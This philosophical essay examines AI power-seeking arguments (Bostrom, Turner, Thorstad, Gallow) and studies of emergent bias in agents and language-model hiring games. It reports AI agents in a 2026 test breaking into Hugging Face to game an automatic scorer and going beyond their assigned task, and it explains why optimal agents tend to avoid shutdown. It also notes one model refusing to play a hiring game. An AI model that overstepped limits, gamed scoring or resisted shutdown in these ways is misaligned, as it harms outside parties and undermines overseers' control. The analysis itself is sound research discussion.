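Bostrom's argument has two parts. The first, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal (a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake). He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A highly intelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on Boracay or to calculate the decimals of pi. Bostrom allows a few exceptions. For example, a very simple system may be unable to hold a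 complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

A sufficiently intelligent machine might discover that suffering is bad and still not want to prevent it. The philosopher David Hume held that a belief never moves anyone to act without some desire, and if he was right, the discovery alone would not make the machine act. Bostrom's thesis could hold even if Hume was wrong, because the machine might have another desire strong enough to override the one the belief produced. Bostrom also borrows a character from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational, but the man could still be an excellent planner, and a machine's power would come from its planning.

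The orthogonality thesis is only about which minds are possible. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people confuse this with a claim about which minds are likely, and so overstate the chance of hostile AI. Bostrom separately says that a machine that cares only about pi would probably be easier to build than one that values human welfare, but that was a guess about engineering made before large language models. Developers now start from a network trained on human writing, so their methods seem less likely to produce a mind that cares only about pi.

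The second part is instrumental convergence. Bostrom lists five means that would help an agent with almost any final goal:

- **Survival.** A machine that still exists tomorrow can work on its goal tomorrow.
- **Keeping the same goal.** If someone changes its goal, it will stop working towards the present one.
- **Greater intelligence.** Better reasoning leads to better decisions.
- **Better technology.** The machine can get more of what it wants from the same materials.
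- **Resources.** Nearly every project needs energy, matter and computing power.

He qualifies most of these. Greater intelligence, for instance, has drawbacks, and an agent may do better without it. A sea squirt larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently, and then digests part of its own brain.

We can put the two theses together in five steps.

1. A capable machine may have a final goal that gives human welfare no weight.
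2. For most such goals, more resources and continued operation make success more likely.
3. A capable planner will notice this, and will act on it when the gain exceeds the cost.
4. Humans depend on many of the same resources, and they may be able to switch the machine off.
5. The machine will therefore take what humans need, or stop them from interfering, unless something prevents it or makes it unprofitable.

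None of these steps involves an attitude towards humans. If beavers occupied the land and could reach the switch, the same argument would apply to them. Bostrom's pi machine would cooperate with people for as long as it expected cooperation to yield more digits, and would destroy them in pursuit of the same goal once it expected that to yield more.

### Dividing a hundred units of land

An invented example shows how much depends on the welfare weight, the number w by which an agent multiplies another party's welfare. Suppose an agent controls 100 units of land. It keeps f units, leaves the rest to humans, and chooses f to maximise

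log f + w log(100 − f).

The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before. The agent should add land until its gain from one more unit, 1/f, equals the weighted loss to humans, w/(100 − f), so f = 100/(1 + w).

| Welfare weight w | Agent keeps | Humans get |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.1 | about 91 | about 9 |
| 0.01 | about 99 | about 1 |
| 0 | 100 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 100 | 0 |

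The last two agents make the same choice for different reasons. The indifferent agent takes everything because land is useful to it, while the hostile agent also likes to see humans go without.

An indifferent agent and a hostile one behave differently when harming humans requires giving something up. Suppose the agent holds 80 units of land and humans live on the other 20, a salt marsh that the agent cannot use. It could ruin half of the marsh, but only by giving up 5 units of its own land. The indifferent agent would decline, since it would lose land and gain nothing. The agent with a weight of −0.5 would accept, and would give up as much as 23 units to do this damage. With a weight of −0.05, it would give up fewer than 3. The amount an agent will give up to do harm that is otherwise useless to it therefore measures its hostility.

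A small positive weight protects people only if each extra unit of land is worth less to the agent than the last. If every unit were worth the same to whoever held it, the agent would maximise f + w(100 − f) and take everything at any weight below 1, even 0.9. Bostrom gives a reason to think a very advanced machine's use for resources might diminish slowly or never quite end. A machine that wanted only 32 paperclips could make them and then go on using resources to check its count. Each check would be worth less than the last, but the machine would continue if checking had no downside and it had nothing better to do.

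Prejudice requires a comparison, so suppose the agent also has a machine neighbour whose interests matter in the same way as the humans' do. Under the same logarithmic formula, the three parties receive land in proportion to their weights, with the agent's own weight set at 1. If the agent gives humans and the neighbour a weight of 0.1 each, they get about 8.3 units each. If it gives humans 0.1 and the neighbour 0.5, humans get about 6.3 units and the neighbour about 31. The agent is prejudiced against humans only in the second case, though they do nearly as badly in the first. They do worst when the agent gives both them and the neighbour zero weight, which involves no prejudice.

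### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner and colleagues tried to put instrumental convergence on a mathematical footing in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019). Their agent moves between a finite number of states, collects a reward in each, and follows whatever plan brings the highest total. They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [V*(s) − R(s)].

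V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect starting from s, R(s) is the reward in s, and the average is taken over the reward functions the agent might have. The agent's patience is γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives the value of a reward one step later relative to the same reward now. The fraction in front converts a long-run total into something like a reward per step. Power in this sense is the ability to do well across the range of goals the agent might have.

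For example, an agent might be able either to let someone switch it off for good or to enter a room with three positions and move freely among them. The rewards 1, 2, 3 and 4 can be assigned to the off state and the three positions in 24 ways. The off state has a power of 2.5, its average reward across those cases. The room has a power of 3.75, the average reward of its best position, because the agent can choose where to go. A patient agent accepts being switched off only when the off state has the reward of 4, which happens in 6 of the 24 cases. In the other 18 it avoids shutdown, although nobody gave it a wish to survive.

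Turner and colleagues proved a general version of this. If one region contains a copy of everything the agent could do in another, then under most reassignments of the rewards the larger region gives the agent at least as much power, and under certain further conditions the agent tends to do best by going there. The paper also shows cases in which a move that gives more power is a detour and is less likely to be the best one, so the result is not true merely by definition. Based on the theorems, Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that patient agents will accumulate resources at the expense of others.

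Later work relaxed the assumption that the agent plans perfectly. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) extends the result to many kinds of decision-maker that someone can direct toward different outcomes by changing a setting. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies it to trained systems, but only to the extent that they optimise the reward they were trained on. Experiments are needed to determine whether a given system does this.

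The philosopher David Thorstad criticised such theorems in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024) and *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). He imagines replacing the off state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep, that an agent can move between but never leave. If Dreamland had five states in the small example, the highest reward would fall there in five cases out of eight, so most patient agents would go there. Developers could then solve the problem by telling their machines about Dreamland. If this seems absurd because an intelligent agent would see that the sheep-counting states are all much the same, then counting states was also a poor way to predict what the agent would do about shutdown.

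Thorstad is right about the counting, but Bostrom's informal reason for expecting machines to resist shutdown does not depend on it. A machine with a report to finish cannot finish it while switched off or in Dreamland.

Thorstad also asks why it matters what an agent would do if someone shuffled its values. He prefers helping an old lady across the road to robbing her. A shuffle could reverse that preference, and adding blackmail and murder to the list of options would increase the number of shuffles that favour crime. This doesn't make it likely that he would have become a criminal, because he didn't get his values at random. Training doesn't assign a machine's values at random either. The theorems describe what a large set of possible agents would do, so an argument about actual machines also needs an account of which agents training tends to produce.

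### Useful things that nobody pursues

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow accepts for the sake of argument that a superintelligent agent's desires are random. He gives each possible world a number for how much the agent wants it, and each number is drawn independently. He then proves that for any two acts in a one-off decision, the agent is as likely to prefer the first as the second. Taking over the world is one such act, and an agent with random desires might dislike the result.

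With three or more options, Gallow finds that random desires slightly favour acts that leave less to chance. In one of his examples, the chances that they favour each of the three options are about 38, 33 and 29 per cent, rather than a third each. In decisions with several stages, he also finds a bias towards keeping one's desires and towards acts that leave more choices for later. He finds no general bias towards survival, intelligence, technology or resources, and concludes that instrumental rationality gives at best weak support to the prediction of catastrophe.

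The result depends on what "random" means. Gallow's agent is as likely to want a world in which it has less land as one in which it has more, and it may care intensely about details no developer would think of. The goals people give machines have more structure. A goal such as proving theorems or scoring high on a test can be met in many different worlds, and computing power helps bring about a good share of them. Gallow considers it a fair concern that training for a task would make a desire to do that task more likely than other desires, though he sets it aside. His proof therefore counts against the claim that nearly every conceivable goal leads to resource-seeking, but much less against the claim that many of the goals people actually set would do so.

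There are exceptions even among ordinary goals. If a machine's only goal is to bring you a quart of milk as soon as possible, acquiring land and computers would delay the milk. That delay works against its goal, as it would not for the machine checking its 32 paperclips. An open-ended goal with no urgency gives a machine a much stronger reason to gather resources than an errand does.

The philosophers Southan, Ward and Semler dispute the item on Bostrom's list that Gallow's proofs support. In *A timing problem for instrumental convergence* (2025), they argue that rationality does not require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal is not failing to take the means to something it still wants. That seems correct as a point about consistency, but it leaves open what an agent would do if it saw that someone was about to change its goal and so prevent the result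 it was working for.

An agent also may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Gallow says that a billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't trying to become a billionaire, because he doesn't value the money more than the time it would take. Thorstad could use money too, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power may help with many goals, that many agents may therefore pursue some of it, and that many agents may pursue so much that humanity would permanently lose control of its future if they succeeded. Only the third claim supports the prediction of catastrophe, and arguments for the first do not establish the third.

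In the terms of the land example, Thorstad declines to rob the bank because his w is well above zero. Instrumental convergence explains what an agent with a very low weight would do, but it gives no reason to think the weight will be low. Carlsmith tries to supply one in his version of the argument, adding that developers will find it much harder to build systems with the right goals than systems that only look good enough to use.

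The evidence for this premise includes many small failures. In one case that Thorstad cites, designers wanted a system to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's bottom face. It learned to turn the red block upside down instead. He replies that a system that exploits a misplaced reward like this is far from being willing to sacrifice humanity, and that many of the examples come from very simple systems. He told GPT-4o, an older language model, to imagine itself a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said this would cause unnecessary harm.

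The refusal shows that a language model can recognise a moral objection that a simple reward would leave out. It is weaker evidence of how an agent would act with a hard task, real tools and a score to earn, because the model lost nothing by giving the right answer.

### Whether a clever machine would change its mind

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, suspect that the argument uses "intelligence" in two senses. When people imagine a machine escaping human control, they picture something like a better human mind, able to step back from a task and see it in a wider setting. When they say that any intelligence can serve any goal, they mean only skill at finding ways to achieve a goal. A foot soldier can be very good at carrying out orders, but a general has to see when it would be better to lose the battle. A machine with the general's kind of intelligence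 could step back from its own goal, as people do, and might well revise it.

Müller and Cannon imagine a greatly improved version of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. To be dangerous, it must be able to think that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. Yet the argument seems to work only if it never thinks that some things matter more than winning at Go. Müller and Cannon find it arbitrary to suppose that it could have the first kind of thought but not the second.

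A defender of the argument doesn't have to draw such a line, because the machine could have all of these thoughts and act on only some of them. The thought about being turned off changes its plans because it already wants to win, but the thought that some things matter more than Go will change them only if it already values something besides winning. It might understand what people mean by cruelty and still use that knowledge only to predict their behavior.

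Müller and Cannon anticipate this answer and say that anyone who gives it needs an argument that moral insight can exist without moral motivation. Kant and others held that someone who really knows what is right has a reason to do it and is motivated by that reason. Bostrom replies that a machine might lack the faculty that turns moral facts into motives and still be extremely good at planning. Neither side has proved its case, but Bostrom's reply shows that using "intelligence" to mean planning ability doesn't make the argument invalid, and planning ability is also what the machine would need to get out of control.

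Their objection is stronger when applied to the systems that companies actually build. People revise one goal in light of others, but a machine whose only goal is to calculate decimals of pi has no others to weigh it against. A model trained on human writing, and then on examples of considerate answers, probably has several tendencies that can conflict, so reflection might change what it does, though how much is uncertain. In any case, Müller and Cannon accept that a system with only instrumental intelligence could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly, so indifference can be dangerous long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

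### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI let two staff from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research examine the incident. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep them apart, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

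The agents' motive had little to do with Hugging Face. Some of the tasks were impossible because of an unintended fault in the test, and agents given those tasks looked for another way to get a passing score. METR judged that they seemed to attack mainly to understand how the automatic scorer worked, and less to steal the answers. The agents went ahead even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned task. However, according to a passage quoted in the comments on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior*, at least one agent called what another was doing malicious and decided not to take part.

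This case resembles the five steps on a small scale. The agents' goal, a passing score, sounds harmless, but they harmed an outside company because it seemed to have information that would help. The case is also relevant to Thorstad's conversation with GPT-4o, since these agents could tell they were overstepping and most of those active at the time did so anyway. It falls far short of the catastrophic pursuit of power that he asks his opponents to demonstrate.

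The agents may have given human welfare some weight and still gone ahead with the break-in. Suppose an agent values a passing score at 10 and expects the break-in to do 2 units of harm to people. With a welfare weight of 1, it would value the plan at 10 − 2 = 8 and go ahead, as it would with any weight below 5. The same conduct could come from an agent that cared nothing about the people affected, one that cared but wanted the score more, or one that badly underestimated the damage. A hostile agent might also have acted this way, because the break-in that harmed people was also how the agents hoped to get clues. Evidence of hostility would be damage that put the agents at a disadvantage and brought them no closer to a passing score.

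The case also doesn't show prejudice, which would require a comparison between how the agents treat humans and how they treat someone else. Nobody tested whether they would have spared a victim that was itself a machine. METR did find that some agents risked failing their own tasks by joining experiments to get information for the group, which might suggest that they valued other agents' success. But METR also reports that agents sometimes did this when they believed they had already spoiled their own chances, so they may have had little to lose. Sharing information could also have helped each of them to pass.

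The inquiry also had practical limits. The investigators had six days at OpenAI and more than a thousand very long transcripts, so they left much of the analysis to AI agents that METR describes as often unreliable. Their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report.

According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants fuller inquiries into whether particular training runs reinforced such behaviour, and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Studying the second question could help to measure how much weight the agents give to human welfare. In a closed simulation, an experimenter could keep the value of a passing score fixed and increase the harm to people until the agents refused to go on, checking that they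 understood the harm. The experimenter could then repeat the test with the same harm to machines with comparable interests, to see whether the agents stopped sooner for machines than for humans.

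## Can artificial agents develop prejudice that nobody taught them?

The machines in the last section treated humans well or badly because of the goals and welfare weights they started with. A bias against a group can also develop in agents that start without one. Researchers have produced such bias in two ways, neither of which requires a designer who dislikes anyone. In the first, simple programs copy the most successful programs among them, and a habit of discounting outsiders spreads because it benefits the agents that have it. In the second, a single decision-maker tries out members of several groups and stops after a few lucky or unlucky results.

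### A donation game among a hundred agents

Whitaker and colleagues simulated 100 agents, divided into sub-populations by a fixed trait rather like nationality. In each game, the program picks one agent as a possible donor and another as the recipient, and the donor decides whether to give. If it does, the donor gives up 0.7 units for each unit the recipient gains, and the recipient may never have a chance to return the gift. Agents can still gain by giving, because it builds their reputation, which other agents consider when deciding whom to help. Biologists call this indirect reciprocity.

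Each agent has two reputations, both between −5 and 5. The universal reputation is how a neutral observer would judge its conduct, and the in-group reputation is how agents with the same trait and the same prejudice level α judge it. Giving raises both reputations by a point. Refusing lowers both by a point, unless the recipient had a lower reputation than the donor, which justifies the refusal. The rule that did best in the simulations was to give only to agents whose reputation was at least as high as the donor's.

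For example, a donor with a reputation of 2 on both scales might meet an outsider with a universal reputation of 3. If the donor's α is 0, the outsider counts as a 3 and the donor gives. If α is 0.5, the outsider counts as 3 × (1 − 0.5) = 1.5, and the donor refuses. The donor's group applies the same discount and finds the refusal justified, so the donor's in-group reputation stays at 2. A neutral observer sees an agent with a 2 refuse an agent with a 3, so the donor's universal reputation drops to 1. The donor forgoes the reputation point it would have earned by giving, but it keeps what it would have given, and its reputation falls only outside its group.

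When α is 0.5, an outsider's highest possible reputation, 5, counts as 2.5, so a donor with an in-group reputation of 3 or more refuses every outsider, whatever the outsider has done. That looks much like Allport's resistance to new knowledge. Some discount might still be reasonable, because an agent can earn a universal reputation of 3 entirely through gifts to its own group, and such a record is weak evidence of how it treats strangers.

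A generation lasts 5,000 games. Each agent then has a one-in-ten chance of replacing its strategy with a copy of another agent's, and the agents that gained most are the most likely to be copied. Every element of the copied strategy, including α, has a 1 per cent chance of changing at random. Whitaker and colleagues repeated this for 50,000 generations in most of their experiments, and averaged the results of ten runs.

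### When discounting outsiders paid

The first experiment had five sub-populations. Every agent began with an α of 0, and nearly every part of its strategy could evolve. Prejudice appeared within 10,000 generations. The agents also came to play mostly with their own group and copy mostly from it. Cooperation survived within groups, but agents lost gifts that outsiders would otherwise have given them.

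The reason is which reputation an agent depends on. When four games in five take place within the group, an agent that refuses outsiders keeps the reputation that brings it most of what it receives. Agents without prejudice then do worse, because they keep giving to outsiders who give little back. Among these unprejudiced agents, refusing everyone begins to be the most successful strategy. When nine games in ten are with outsiders, the universal reputation matters far more, so agents that refuse outsiders do worse. Prejudice could become established even when only 40 per cent of games took place within the group.

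Agents could also copy successful strategies from the whole population instead of from their own group, and this lowered the average level of prejudice however much the groups mixed. The results became less predictable, though, with occasional outbreaks of very prejudiced agents. Learning widely also helped cooperation. Whitaker and colleagues describe three combinations that lead to about the same amount of cooperation, with very different amounts of prejudice:

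| Games within the group | Copying within the group | Average α |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 50% | 0–0.1 |
| 20–70% | 30% | 0.3–0.4 |
| 80–90% | 90% | 0.6–0.7 |

Prejudice was hard to remove once every agent had it. In another experiment, all agents began with an α of 1, which gives outsiders no credit. An agent that lost its prejudice through a random change then had few outsiders willing to give to it. Having more sub-populations helped, because unprejudiced agents could appear in several of them and give to one another as outsiders. But this worked only when nine games in ten were with outsiders.

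Prejudice was greater when the two sub-populations were unequal in size. It stayed comparatively low when they were the same size and agents had an even mixture of inside and outside contact. When the sizes were split ninety to ten, prejudice took hold in the smaller sub-population, where each agent has fewer others to copy and a habit that benefits agents spreads quickly. It then passed to the larger one through agents that copied from the whole population. Prejudice also depends on how much an agent gives up to make a gift. Whitaker and colleagues set this amount fairly high, and note that a lower one would lead to less prejudice, since agents would gain less by refusing to give.

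### Could the simulation have produced anything else?

The model limited α to 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1, so an agent could give an outsider full credit or less for a good record, but not extra credit. A bias in favor of outsiders therefore could not evolve. Most experiments also began with every α at 0, so the average could only rise from there.

If the random changes pick evenly among the five values, α would drift to an average of about 0.5 even if it did not affect an agent's success. The middle row of the table, at 0.3 to 0.4, is therefore no evidence that prejudice helped agents succeed. The other two rows are stronger evidence that α affected success, because drift alone would not keep the average near zero in one kind of society and raise it to 0.6 or 0.7 in another.

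The formula also makes a prejudiced donor rate outsiders with bad reputations more favourably than an unprejudiced donor would. Reputations can be negative, and multiplying a negative number by (1 − α) brings it closer to zero. When α is 0.5, for example, a reputation of −4 counts as −2. So α measures how far an agent disregards an outsider's record, good or bad. Human prejudice seldom works like that, since people who despise a group are usually quick to remember its members' offences.

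The agents in this study were short lists of numbers, and the only groups they could become prejudiced against were groups of other such agents. No agent represented a human, and the study included no robots or language models, although press accounts presented it as a story about robots becoming bigoted. Whitaker and colleagues claim only that populations of machines might be open to prejudice if they have to share resources with others they may never meet again. Their simulation supports this as a possibility, but it doesn't estimate how likely it is in machines that people actually use, whose developers can decide which versions to copy.

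### Favouritism without a discount

Other simulations produce a similar result without representing prejudice as a number. Ross Hammond and Robert Axelrod's *Evolution of Contingent Altruism When Cooperation Is Expensive* (2006), which Whitaker and colleagues cite, belongs to a family of models in which agents carry an arbitrary mark and can help others who share it. If offspring inherit both the mark and the habit of helping, help tends to reach other helpers, and telling insiders from outsiders can make cooperation easier to sustain.

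Hammond and Axelrod's agents look only at the other agent's mark, whereas Whitaker's look at what the other agent has done and give outsiders less credit for it. Whitaker and colleagues regard the first as favouritism and only the second as prejudice. A good reputation can sometimes win over an agent that discounts it by a quarter, but not one that looks only at the mark, though an outsider who gets nothing from either might not notice the difference.

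Nakamura and Masuda (2012), in *Groupwise information sharing promotes ingroup favoritism in indirect reciprocity*, also removed the double standard. Their agents help anyone with a good reputation and refuse anyone with a bad one, and every group judges conduct by the same rule. The only difference between insiders and outsiders is how information travels. Each group has one observer, who watches everyone and shares opinions only with that group. Observers occasionally make mistakes.

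Under a rule called stern judging, helping someone bad is itself bad. Suppose group B's observer wrongly records an agent as bad, while group A's observer records it as good. If a member of group A helps that agent, group A approves, but group B judges the helper bad for helping a bad agent. When members of group B later refuse to help the helper, group A judges them bad for refusing a good agent. One error can therefore lead to a long chain of disagreements between the groups. Disagreements within a group are rare because members act on their own observer's opinions, and that observer finds their conduct justified.

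If observers make mistakes 1 per cent of the time, insiders have a good reputation in 99 per cent of cases and outsiders in only 50 per cent, which is no better than chance. Nakamura and Masuda also tried a milder rule, simple standing, under which helping somebody always counts as good. Most chains of disagreement then end quickly. With the same error rate and half of all games inside the group, 97 per cent of outsiders have a good reputation.

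AI purchasing agents might end up in the same position if they shared ratings with one another and human buyers kept theirs separately. Each side would judge its own members soundly but think poorly of the other's, even though everyone applied the same rule fairly. The agents' low opinion of humans would lack support, which meets half of the fourth requirement for prejudice. It would not necessarily meet the other half, resistance to correction, because merging the two sets of ratings would remove the disagreement. But an agent that trusted the ratings it already had would have no particular reason to ask for the human buyers' ratings.

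### Learning from too few trials

A single agent can form a bias quickly, without the population and many generations that selection needs. For example, a purchasing agent might have to choose between human and AI contractors, knowing nothing about either group, when both succeed at 70 per cent of their jobs. It tries one of each, then always hires from the group with the better success rate so far.

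There is a 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent chance that the human fails and the AI succeeds. The success rate recorded for humans is then 0 per cent. The rate for AIs will fall as failures come in, but it can never reach 0 because it includes one success, so the agent will never try a human again. There is also a 21 per cent chance that the AI fails and the human succeeds, in which case the agent never tries another AI. When the first two results are the same, one side can still fall behind later and stay there, with equal odds for each.

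The mistake lasts because the agent's choices determine what evidence it gets. A side that starts with good luck keeps getting work, so its record drops to its true level, but a side that starts with bad luck gets no more work, so its record stays wrong. By Allport's test, the agent is open to new knowledge, because it would correct its estimate at once if somebody showed it the records of a hundred human contractors. But much like Solomon before he left his village, it never collects that knowledge.

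Bai, Fiske and Griffiths (2021) applied this idea to human stereotypes in *Globally Inaccurate Stereotypes Can Result from Locally Adaptive Exploration*. They argue that a stereotype can be wrong overall even though each step that led to it made sense at the time. Computer scientists call this problem the trade-off between exploration (trying something uncertain to learn about it) and exploitation (using what has worked so far).

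### Sixteen models run a hiring office

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Develop Novel Social Biases Through Adaptive Exploration*, tested language models with a hiring game that psychologists had used on people. The model acts as a consultant to the mayor of an invented town, whose residents come from four villages called Tufa, Aima, Reku and Weki. Each of the 40 rounds has one vacancy and one applicant from each village. The model picks an applicant, learns whether the hire was a good fit, and earns a point if it was. Every applicant has a 90 per cent chance of success in every job, but the model isn't told this.

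The twenty jobs fall into four classes, according to how warm and how competent people expect those who do them to be. Doctors rank high on both and janitors low on both, while lawyers count as competent but cold and childcare aides as warm but less competent. Wu and colleagues wanted to know whether the models would sort the villages into different classes of job. For each group they measured how evenly its hires were spread:

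H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃ + p₄ log₂ p₄),

where each p is the share of the group's hires in one class. An even spread gives H = 2, and a group that gets jobs in only one class has H = 0. The stratification score is 2 minus the average H, so it runs from 0 for no sorting to 2 for complete segregation.

| Who did the hiring | Stratification score |
|---|---|
| Random assignment | 0.25 |
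| Human participants | 0.84 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B, giving reasons before each choice | 0.89 |
| Average of the leading models | 1.39 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, answering directly | 1.79 |
| OpenAI o3 | 1.83 |

Random assignment scores above 0 because forty hires are too few to come out perfectly even. If most of each group's hires are in one class and the rest are spread evenly over the other three, a score like the human participants' means that about three quarters of a group's hires are in its main class, and a score of 1.39 means about nine tenths.

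The human figure comes from 200 people recruited online in the United States, who earned a bonus for good hires. Wu and colleagues tested sixteen models, running each one thirty times in each condition. None of the models was newer than 2025, so the scores describe systems that developers have since replaced. The models behaved similarly when they assigned refugees to Canadian cities or conscripts to military camps, and when they worked through a standard agent program that lets a model reason and use a tool.

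The bias varied from run to run, about as unpredictably as with human participants. Tufas might become the doctors in one run and the janitors in another. This suggests that the sorting came mostly from early luck and little from the sound of the names. To check further, Wu and colleagues gave several models single vacancies with no history and combined 400 of these choices. The scores ranged from 0.03 to 0.23. Random assignment scores 0.25, so they concluded that the models had no prior associations.

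That comparison is too generous, because chance produces 0.25 with forty hires but should produce only about 0.02 with 400. Claude Sonnet 4 had the highest score in this check when it answered directly, and in the main game its choices varied much less between runs than those of any other model. Some of its sorting may therefore have come from associations it already had, or from a tendency to favour certain names. The other models' results are cleaner evidence that a bias can come from experience.

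### Why the more capable models did it more

In every model family Wu and colleagues compared, the newer and larger models sorted the villages more. Claude Sonnet 4 scored more than eight times as high as the older Claude 3 Haiku when both answered directly. Models that did well on BBQ, a set of questions testing whether a model relies on familiar stereotypes, tended to do worse in the hiring game. A developer who used only BBQ would have thought the problem was shrinking.

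Wu and colleagues suggest that better models rely more on past outcomes. After a Reku does well as a banker, for example, a stronger model hires another Reku as a manager. A weak model may choose almost at random, which happens to be fair. This explanation fits the results, but the experiments do not rule out other causes.

There are about ten vacancies in each class. An agent that followed the simple rule of changing groups only after a failure would give all ten to the same group whenever the first nine hires succeeded. At a success rate of 90 per cent, the chance of that is 0.9⁹, or about 39 per cent. At a success rate of 10 per cent, the agent would change groups after most hires. When Wu and colleagues lowered the rate to 10 per cent, the models sorted less, but most of them still sorted more than random assignment would.

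In the models' defence, every applicant was equally good, so sorting them by village lost the models no points, and trying somebody new would have gained them none. Wu and colleagues therefore ran another version, with GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, in which each group was best at one class of job (90 per cent success) and worse at the others (85, 80 and 75). Afterwards they asked the models which group was most likely to succeed at a given job. The models named the right group 26.3 per cent of the time, compared with 25 per cent for random guessing. Doubling the number of rounds to 80 made no difference.

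Even a perfect experimenter would have struggled with this test, though. Telling a success rate of 90 per cent from one of 85 with reasonable confidence takes roughly 350 hires from each group, and the models had about ten vacancies per class to divide among four groups. The result shows that the models' opinions had almost no connection with the facts and that the models acted on them when sorting people, but not that a model that experimented more would have found the truth.

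This also affects whether we can say the models were prejudiced or only that they discriminated. The main game records whom a model hired, and a model could keep hiring Tufas as doctors without thinking that Wekis would be worse. After the game, the human participants rated some groups as more competent or caring, which is better evidence of an attitude. A group that is passed over for lawyers' jobs may still get the doctors' jobs, so losing one class of job doesn't necessarily mean being valued less in general. Being passed over becomes a disadvantage when the jobs differ in pay or respect, as they do here.

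### Which remedies worked

Asking the models to explain their reasoning before each choice usually reduced the sorting slightly, but often not by enough to rule out chance. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, had no clear effect on three of the four models tested and a small effect on the fourth. Wu and colleagues also tried asking for fair decisions, describing the model as valuing equality, and saying that the town values diversity. These instructions helped some models, but much less than changing what the model earned. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to play when it was described as valuing equality.

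The most effective change was a bonus for variety. On top of the point for a good hire, the model earned 1/(1 + n), where n is the number of people from the same group it had already hired for that class of job. The first Tufa hired for a medical or teaching post earned an extra 1 and the fourth 0.25, so after three Tufas, hiring someone from a village not yet tried earned 0.75 more than hiring another Tufa. With this bonus, almost every model except Gemini sorted the groups less than random assignment would, and less than people given the same bonus did.

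This shows that the models could spread jobs across the groups when the goal rewarded it, but not that they judged the groups more accurately, because the bonus rewards variety regardless of how the hires turn out. Wu and colleagues also found that the bonus can lower the success rate when the groups do differ in what they are good at.

Giving more information about the applicants also reduced stratification, especially when the information was relevant. In the refugee version, stating each person's age and education lowered the stratification score by 0.70 on average, while stating hair colour and tattoo shape lowered it by 0.42. Even then, Gemini and Claude still sorted people by ethnic group to some extent.

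A cheaper remedy for the purchasing agent would be to set aside one job in ten as an experiment and toss a coin to decide whether a human or an AI gets it. About five jobs in a hundred would then go to humans even if the agent rated them poorly, and an unlucky first result would soon stop mattering. If humans really were worse, and succeeded at 50 per cent of jobs instead of 70, the experiment would lead to about one more failed job in every hundred.

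### What would turn the bias against humans

Neither mechanism singles out humans by itself. In the donation game, an agent applies its α to all outsiders alike, so a machine that discounted humans would discount rival machines just as much. Humans would be the particular victims only if machines of every make counted as one group, dealt mostly with one another and copied mostly from one another. AI agents that earned their income from human customers would be closer to the case in which nine games in ten are with outsiders, where prejudice was a losing strategy.

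When agents learn from only a few trials, the direction of each agent's error depends on luck, so the errors of separate agents partly cancel out. If a thousand purchasing agents each ran the two-contractor test, about 210 would immediately give up on humans and about 210 would give up on AIs. A rejected human could still find work with the rest. But if one agent ran the test and a thousand copies adopted its conclusion, there would be a 21 per cent chance that all thousand refused humans. Sharing the raw results is safer than sharing the conclusion. With a thousand trials of each kind, the success rates for humans and AIs would both be close to 70 per cent, and the agents' belief would be nearly right. They should still not give every job to whichever side was a fraction of a percentage point ahead, because that would turn a trivial difference into complete exclusion.

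Several ordinary features of business could tilt the early evidence against humans:

- **Which side the agent tries first.** AI contractors are easy for software to reach. An agent that tries an AI first, and looks elsewhere only if that job fails, will never try a human in 70 per cent of cases.
- **How quickly results arrive.** A fast AI contractor may finish ten jobs before a human finishes one. There is a 30 per cent chance that the one human job fails and leaves humans with a record of zero. The chance that all ten AI jobs fail is about six in a million. The side with fewer early trials therefore carries nearly all the risk of an unlucky start.
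- **What counts as a failure.** If the agent marks slow replies as failures when the company does not need fast ones, humans who succeed 70 per cent of the time may appear to succeed only 50 per cent of the time. In the test with one trial each, the chance of abandoning humans straight away rises from 21 to 35 per cent, and the chance of abandoning AIs falls to 15.
- **Who gets the hard jobs.** A company may call in a human only when the work is difficult. Say that either kind of contractor succeeds at 90 per cent of easy jobs and 50 per cent of hard ones. If AIs get an even mixture and humans get only hard jobs, the records will read 70 and 50 per cent, although neither side is better than the other.

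Extra trials would eventually correct an unlucky start, but not the last two problems, because the agent would be collecting more of the same misleading evidence. To fix those, somebody would have to compare humans and AIs on similar jobs and measure success by what the company wanted.

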